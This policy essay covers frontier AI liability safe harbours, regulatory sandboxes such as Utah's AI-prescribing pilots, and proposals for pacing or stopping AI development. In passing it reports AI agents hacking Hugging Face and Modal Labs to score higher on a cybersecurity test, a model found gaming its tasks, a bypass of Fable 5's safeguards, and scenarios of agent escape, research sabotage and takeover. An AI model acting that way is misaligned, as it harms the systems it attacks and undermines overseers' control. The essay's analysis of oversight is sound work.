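The expiry date is the best part of the idea, because a bad standard would not last long. But none of the conditions deals with catastrophic risk, and an exemption based on public use would miss a powerful model kept for a company's own research. As a substitute for a pause, the idea would have provided hardly any of the safety called for in the open letter.

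### When the bargain leaves the public worse off

An example with invented numbers shows why so many groups objected to California's original offer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, all of which its developer would have to pay for. The developer's expected liability is $100 million. Meeting the standard costs $40 million and removes that liability, so the developer accepts the offer and saves an expected $60 million.

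Now suppose the standard is weak and cuts the chance of disaster only to 1.9%. The developer has spent $40 million to reduce expected harm by $5 million, which is a poor use of money no matter who pays. The remaining $95 million of expected harm goes uncompensated.

Protection also discourages developers from taking precautions beyond the standard. If another precaution cost $10 million and halved the remaining risk, it would prevent $47.5 million of expected harm. A developer would pay for it if victims could sue, but a protected developer has no financial reason to. The Senate committee expected this kind of "check-the-box" behaviour.

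Supporters of legal safe harbours can reply that lawmakers should set stronger standards, give only partial protection or require insurance. The next table shows the results of each change in the same model, with dollar amounts in millions.

| Offer | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
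| Full protection, weak standard | 1.9% | 40 | 5 | 95 |
| Full protection, strong standard | 0.5% | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| Half protection, weak standard | 1.9% | 87.5 | 5 | 47.5 |
| Full protection, weak standard, $1 billion of insurance | 1.9% | 59 | 5 | 76 |

A strong standard makes the biggest difference. But a developer that expected to pay for its disasters would meet this one without any protection, because the $40 million cost of meeting it plus $25 million of remaining liability is less than the $100 million of liability it would otherwise face. The state would be granting protection in return for something the developer would have done anyway.

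The offer therefore makes most sense when developers don't expect to pay for the harm they cause, perhaps because victims couldn't prove what a model did or the damage would exceed the company's assets. But those developers also value protection least. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $20 million, and it wouldn't spend $40 million to remove it. Real companies would probably pay somewhat more than this, because lawsuits are expensive even for the winner and executives dislike uncertainty, but the offer would still appeal least to companies that could cause far more harm than they could pay for.

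Partial protection looks better on closer inspection because the developer still pays half of any claim. The extra precaution, which costs $10 million, would save the developer almost $24 million, so it would still be worth taking. California's abandoned presumption of due care was a form of partial protection, although nobody could have predicted how often victims would overcome it.

Insurance gets some money to victims and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer. But it can't cover everything. Insuring the full $5 billion would cost at least $95 million, and the developer would then refuse the offer. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they have long records of medical mistakes and car crashes but none of AI catastrophes.

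A coalition of Californian advocacy groups suggested a simpler approach of requiring developers to meet the standard and leaving liability unchanged. If a legislature has the votes and a standard worth enforcing, it is hard to see why it should offer legal protection in return for compliance. The best remaining argument for offering it is that legislatures often lack the votes to require compliance.

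### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while the government relaxes some rules for a limited time. Most sandboxes relax fines or licensing requirements but leave the right to sue largely intact, so they avoid much of the problem with California's original bill.

| Sandbox | What it relaxes | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Fines under the Act, for companies that follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith | Set in the plan | Every member state must have access to one; amendments in 2026 extended the original August 2026 deadline |
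| Utah | State rules, by negotiated agreement | 12 months in a recent case | Operating |
| Texas | Some state rules, including licensing | Up to 36 months | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Federal SANDBOX Act | Federal agency rules | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Senator Ted Cruz's bill of September 2025; Congress has not passed it |

Article 57 keeps participants liable for damage to other people and lets the authorities suspend a test. The Cruz bill is more generous to companies. If an agency did not answer a request in time, the White House science office would assume the agency had no objection, so an understaffed agency could lose control of its own rules.

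Texas also has a legal safe harbour outside its sandbox. A company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law, for instance through adversarial testing, has a defence. This encourages companies to look for problems, which the original Californian bill discouraged.

States can relax only their own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), notes that federal requirements still apply and asks whether an AI prescriber is a medical device that needs FDA permission.

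### Utah's acne pilot

Utah reviews a proposal internally, sends it to outside experts and tries to make the product fail before agreeing to any regulatory relief, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Applicants must also submit an insurance policy. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

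Physicians' oversight loosens in stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | Review every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Three | Everyone after that | Review a sample, plus every escalation or side effect | None; the pilot ends in October 2027 |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly samples in the third stage, but Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports a 10% sample each month. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The approval requirement keeps oversight tight if officials do nothing.

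Utah's agreement with Nolla gives the company permission to operate more than protection from claims by patients it harms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves in force every law it does not expressly waive. Patients who suffer physical harm keep most of their legal remedies, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability. The state can also end an agreement at any time and remove a company immediately if it breaks the rules, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

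The safety targets are sensible, but small samples limit what they can show. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 89%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate is probably below 3%, and if none of 500 does, it is probably below 0.6%. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month during the third stage and five are badly wrong, a 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. At that stage, most of the protection comes from patients who report side effects.

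The definition of "agreement" can also determine whether a system meets the standard. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions, was more cautious. Physicians reviewed the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's decisions to renew, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Doctronic would have met a 95% target only by the second figure. Nobody had reported harm to a patient.

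Responsibility for mistakes is less settled. Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But the health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether such a company is liable in the same way as a prescribing doctor. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

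A frontier developer could copy the stages by giving a model first to a few staff, then to vetted customers and finally to everyone. This would catch common problems before they affected many people. Staged release works especially well for acne because one bad prescription for a cream can't do much damage, so 100 patients are a small risk. With a frontier model, a single user or swarm of agents might cause a catastrophe, and the July 2026 incident happened before any customer had the models.

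### What financial sandboxes achieved

Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 and accepted 50 of 146 applications in its first year. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group continued towards a wider launch.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared British firms before and after they entered a regulatory sandbox, and with firms that had not yet entered. Entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15% and made the firm about 50% more likely to raise any. This is fairly good evidence that sandboxes help young companies, partly because investors learn more about the companies. But it provides little evidence on whether customers were safer, and frontier AI developers need little help finding investors.

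In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised not to take action under a lending discrimination law against Upstart, a lender that used machine learning to assess borrowers. The protection applied to a particular model, and in 2022 Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could change the model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. Frontier AI developers change their models much faster than Upstart did, so they might well give up legal protection for the same reason.

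### Protection for researchers and for rivals who cooperate

Some legal safe harbours protect people who help a regime work better. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the proposal.

Progress since then has mostly been voluntary. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this kind of research from the law against bypassing technical protections, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard promise that AI companies can adopt. A legislature could sensibly make such a promise compulsory. The public would lose almost nothing, because the promise protects the people who find flaws and leaves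 developers fully liable for those flaws.

The White House accord calls for six rivals to write a common standard, but competition law makes companies nervous about working together, even on safety. Antitrust protection addresses that fear. The leading American example is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a general law from 1984. If companies register a joint research venture and later lose an antitrust case over it, they pay the actual damages instead of three times as much.

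Registration doesn't make everything legal, because courts still weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Registration would probably cover shared research on how to test models. An agreement to hold models back is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Congress has not passed a version of this protection written for AI safety. If it does, the protection should be narrow and the agreements public, because companies could easily describe an arrangement to keep prices up as a safety measure.

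### The EU code of practice

The EU gives developers a similar but weaker benefit. Those that sign the AI Act's code of practice get less paperwork and more legal certainty, because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. It also takes their commitments into account when it sets fines. For the first year, until August 2026, the Commission's AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

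Signing the code does not give a company immunity. The Commission can still fine it, and victims can still sue it under national law. The code also does not create a formal presumption that a company complies with the Act. A company would get that presumption only by following an official European standard, once one exists.

Even this modest offer attracted most of the main developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, whereas a developer that declined to join a voluntary American scheme would have no such obligation.

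This makes the European arrangement a better model for anyone who wants binding rules. The law sets the duty, the code supplies the detail, and officials can revise the code as they learn more without reopening the law. Its main weakness, which every legal safe harbour shares, is that a developer that faithfully follows a lenient code will look safe on paper. Companies helped to shape the European code, which could make it lenient.

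## Slowing development while the rules are built

Evaluators, standards and a properly staffed regulator could take years to put in place, and a legal safe harbour does not slow developers in the meantime. Pacing might provide that time without stopping development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards a pause as a blunder because AI development would later resume in a worse position. He thinks pacing is different because a government could speed development up or slow it down as its confidence in security changed. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, although several detailed proposals existed by the time he wrote this in November 2026. Those proposals differ enormously in how much time they would give.

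### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked Modal Labs to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

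In the open letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers saw a real risk that automated AI research would push capability beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

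The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder noted that they disagreed with one another, and so many of them could probably support the request because it was modest. It also left open the hardest questions, such as who would slow development, when and by how much. OpenAI's endorsement was just as vague about timing. Mowshowitz reports that the company expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future". But according to Axios, Altman, its chief executive, said the July attack had already forced the company to pause its own training.

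### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei argued that AI development should start slowing immediately, and proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, because otherwise nobody could verify that it was keeping to a slower pace. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. His later proposals can be judged roughly by whether they would gain that much time.

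In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post in two parts, summarises them:

1. A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
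3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. A developer could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. That is much stronger than the bill Anthropic was showing Congress a month earlier. Amodei's essay also reverses that bill's position on state law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

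Anthropic also took some steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, moved more than 100 additional technical staff towards safety and security, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

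Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem very worried. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

### A temporary halt

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published four options in *How to pace the US frontier* in August, a week after the employees' letter. The group calls them tentative and says it put them together in less than a week. It would start with the simplest option and move to the harder ones as officials gained experience.

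The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for itself. The government could require companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. Auditors could enforce this fairly easily, because any frontier training run would break the rule. But companies could still generate data and save it for later training, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Companies would therefore recover some of the lost progress quickly when the halt ended.

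The project regards a halt as a stopgap, partly because of China. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if only the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from new American models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the lead, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute.

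### Minimum shares of compute

A milder option would let training continue but leave little compute for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning money, which makes this easier to accept than a halt.

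Auditors with extensive access would check where the compute went, although according to the project, harsh penalties and protected whistleblowers might be enough without auditors. A company could evade the rules, most obviously by serving a friendly customer that generated training data and sent it back, but also by training on records of what its customers did. The proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data.

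Safety research is harder to police because most research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows much better than a regulator which one its work is mainly for. The project's clever solution is to have auditors check that the company has published its code and results, rather than judge the purpose of the work. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to build better models would pay for all the compute and then have to share what it learned with its rivals.

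However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models people worry about. The project would therefore start with a floor of about 5% and let auditors approve some redactions. It would raise the floor to 25% only if the research produced a lot of safety progress and little extra capability.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the project's more developed proposal, came out in November. It would cap capabilities research directly, at 15% of a company's compute in the main example. In a hypothetical disclosure, a company spends 64% of its compute on such research and 19% on serving customers, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway automated research by about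 a year.

Companies would log every computing job, with details such as the chips, model and data used, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15% might be using 21%.

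A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to its original level about two years after a cut from 64% to 15%. The project's own analysis also found that a constant share gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, although the time would be more valuable later, when the risk is greater and the models could help more with safety research.

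Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to examine where extra compute for safety research should come from. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the risk to 51% in the model. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Of the rules he tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

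In the model, nearly all the benefit comes from more safety research and hardly any from slowing down, which slightly weakens the case for pacing. This result also conflicts with the August proposal, which would reserve most compute for customers. However, the model limits how long regulators may delay any new capability, so it cannot show what a long slowdown would achieve. It also assumes a rate at which compute produces useful knowledge about safety, and nobody has good evidence on that rate.

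### Keeping new models out of research

The government could limit which models researchers can use, instead of limiting compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period is a much shorter version of the same idea.

The rule would delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get new models before the company's researchers did, so people outside the company would have time to notice problems. The rule slows progress most if AI is speeding up research a lot, and hardly at all if it isn't, so someone who doubts that runaway automated research will happen could accept the rule expecting little delay.

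Auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but companies could disguise other research as safety work. The project would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post also pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends, because developers keep adjusting their models. The commenter worried that capabilities would build up during the wait without feedback from real use, although this matters less if customers have the model by then.

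SB 27, a California bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, offers one way to decide when training ends. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the waiting period would start when the developer last changed the model's weights, so a developer that kept adjusting a model would have to keep waiting. It could still give an older model better software tools or let it compute for longer, because neither changes a model's weights.

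A short wait for a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. During a 60-day wait, researchers do 60 days' work instead of 72. With the new model, they can do the missing 12 days' work in ten days, so the wait sets them back ten days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set them back 30 days.

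These losses add up over several generations of models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both are shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

Critics were harsh about the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He optimistically assumed six more generations of Claude once runaway self-improvement begins, so the waits would total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

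### A cap on risk

Compute and model age are only rough proxies for danger. The AI Futures Project's last option would limit the danger directly. The government would appoint several embedded evaluators, who would each estimate the chance that a company's activities over some coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a limit.

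In theory this is the best of the four options. A company could meet the limit by using a less efficient but safer design, by monitoring its models more closely or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. Under a compute cap, it would gain nothing from any of these. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move faster.

In the project's example, the dangerous period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap would reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project calculates that, with three frontier companies, this is an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

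Each company has a 99% chance of getting through a month safely, and three companies working for 17 months add up to 51 company-months. The chance of no disaster in that time is 0.99^51, or about 60%, so the chance of disaster is about 40%. At full speed, a 75% risk over 18 months corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by about 60%, to 1%.

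But pacing is meant to lengthen the period, and a monthly risk keeps accumulating. The next table shows the total chance of disaster with three companies.

| Risk per company per month | After 17 months | After 30 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.5% | 23% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9% | 16% |

If the slowdown added a year to the 18 months, a limit of 1% would allow a total risk of 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6%. A regulator should therefore cap the total risk for the whole period and work out the monthly limit from that cap. The project expects the early months to be safer than later ones, so it would set the highest permitted monthly risk above the average.

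The project admits that even a 1% monthly risk is enormously high, and compares it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, or nearly 14,000 times that limit. The outcome would also be far worse than a plane crash. The project's only defense of the figure is that a lower one might be extremely hard to achieve during such rapid change.

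Nobody could confirm that a company was meeting the limit, either. If all three companies ran a 1% monthly risk, the chance of a year without disaster would be about 70%, and at 2% it would still be about 48%. A year without disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the assessors were right. The assessors would also have to agree on what they were predicting. In a note on this example, the project contrasts late signs of takeover, such as a billion deaths, with early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre. The early signs are more useful because governments may still be able to act, but they are vaguer and harder to agree on.

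The assessors would also face the same pressure from companies and politicians that evaluators would face in an approval regime. Compute limits are much less open to abuse because they apply equally to everyone and auditors can check compliance against records.

By November the project had become more sceptical. Westover argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on contestable judgements while companies pushed hard to continue, and dangerous work might go ahead with the assessors' approval. He adds that it is unwise to slow down only when danger is close, because the means of slowing down may be weaker than expected.

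This criticism also applies to Amodei's fifth principle, which would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capability. The criticism seems right for now, because a regulator could hardly enforce a limit that nobody can measure. Compute limits are less precise, but they look like the better choice for the next few years.

### Comparing the delays

Forecasters have estimated the effect of most of these measures, though not on exactly the same milestones.

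| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
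| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Runaway automated research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. His figures for a 14-day wait assume that developers apply it throughout the period of rapid progress. Those for 60 to 90 days also assume that the wait covers every small improvement to a model, though a real rule would probably cover less.

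The estimates agree partly because they have a common origin. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland, Larsen and Dean all published their figures through the project. If the model exaggerates how much AI will speed up research, all of the forecasts could be wrong. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from how much research each measure stops.

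The measures also work well together. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer compute caps to rules on model age. Ideally they would have both, because a cap slows research immediately and an age rule has more effect later. SB 27 would impose both from April 2027 on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral about it.

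The right time to start is less clear. The AI Futures Project was confident in August that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates coding, which its members expected between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to begin at once, because time gained early might be less useful than time gained later. But they all supported an immediate trial of moderate limits, especially a safety share of 5% to 20%, so that auditors could learn how to check it. This seems sensible even for someone who doubts the forecasts, because a trial would impose little burden and governments would otherwise have to invent the procedures in an emergency.

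### Who sets the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He observes that Amodei's worry led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic's own measures support part of his argument, since the company decides which of its models advance the frontier, how long to wait and when to stop waiting.

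Amodei largely accepts the point. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned people not to trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants a law backed by an agency. OpenAI published its own essay the same day. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on capability that would rise only as safeguards proved effective. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But Parekh points out that the essay gives government no role and describes no means of enforcement.

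Evaluators can't substitute for a law. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post noted that Anthropic could cooperate with METR while the findings were harmless, then withdraw METR's access once an audit threatened to delay training.

Politicians have been slow to take over the job. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but a federal bill would still need the president's signature. Another commenter on the August post estimated that an enforceable federal rule would take four to six years from scratch. Someone else replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. If the four-to-six-year estimate is right, the rule could easily arrive after the period it was supposed to slow down.

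## Ordering a stop and making it hold

An emergency may leave no time to write pacing rules. If a swarm of agents escaped or a training run went badly wrong, a government would need to order a halt at once. The order would have to specify which activity must stop, where the limit is, what evidence justifies the order, who may issue it and how the developer can contest it. The choice of activity matters because withdrawing a model from customers does not stop the company's own researchers from using it to build the next one, and halting a training run does not affect models already in use.

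### Where to draw the line

| Line | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability | Nobody has to define danger | Better software tools can make a model more capable without any training |
| Dangerous capability | Stops only what is dangerous | Tests may find the danger late or miss it |
| Training compute | Developers know it before they start | Better algorithms achieve more under the same cap |
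| Time a violator would need to reach danger | Gives inspectors time to react | Depends on a forecast |

The 2023 open letter proposed a freeze at roughly the then-current level of capability. A freeze that holds each company at its own level protects the leader's advantage, while one that lets the others catch up allows most of the race to continue.

A dangerous-capability threshold comes closest to what people fear. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects it as the main trigger for a stop, because tests cannot reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. The paper favors a compute cap and would use broad capability tests only to adjust it.

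The last line in the table borrows from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, officials would estimate how long a violator would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, and keep that time longer than the time they need to detect and stop the attempt. Suppose a violator could hide 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the dangerous model would take another 10^27 operations. Running at full speed, the chips would need a little over three years. An algorithm six times as efficient would cut that to about six months.

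Officials could lengthen the time a violator would need by permitting fewer chips or weaker models, which gives negotiators something to trade. Estimates of that time would be shaky, though, because AI models now speed up AI research, so the last stage may go faster than earlier ones. In an emergency, a compute cap is probably the easiest limit to apply, and the time a violator would need is a good guide to where to set it.

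### Coordinated pausing

An early proposal relied on developers to stop together. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
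4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The pause would cover training, new releases, access to similar models already in use, and publication of related research. Developers would therefore have to avoid publishing the weights of frontier models.

Under the scheme, a developer that reports a dangerous result loses less ground than if it stopped alone, because its rivals have to stop as well. It therefore has less reason to hide the result. But Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are "similar", and a rival with a slightly different design would surely argue that its model was not similar. They describe four versions of the scheme, based on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty.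 Competition law is a serious obstacle to the version based on an agreement.

Developers have since halted some work on their own. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its own training, but nothing required its rivals to do the same. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes several other cases. In August, Anthropic disclosed two steps it had not announced at the time. It had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was gaming its tasks, and had frozen some training environments in April.

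Also in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In its framework, the company promises to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused internal activities that did not meet tighter security controls and moved Astra into isolated test environments, but development continued. So companies can pause their own work when they find a problem, but they decide how much to pause and when to tell anyone.

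### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced a stop in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could have access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

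The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could yield a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight other models the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the one piece of attack code in dispute. If that is right, the withdrawal did little to keep this ability from attackers.

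The legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used either to control access to an AI model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export.

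Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who sends a prompt receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a considerable stretch to say Anthropic has exported the model to them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure and the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new.

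Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks.

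### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back its next model without receiving any such order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to face limits this severe. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the arrangement a short-term step and objects that, as a long-term default, it would keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI, the government's testing centre.

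The government denied that it had approved anything. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026) and pointed out that the June executive order rules out compulsory clearance. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements, which began in 2024. OpenAI had also just seen a rival lose its two best models overnight, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

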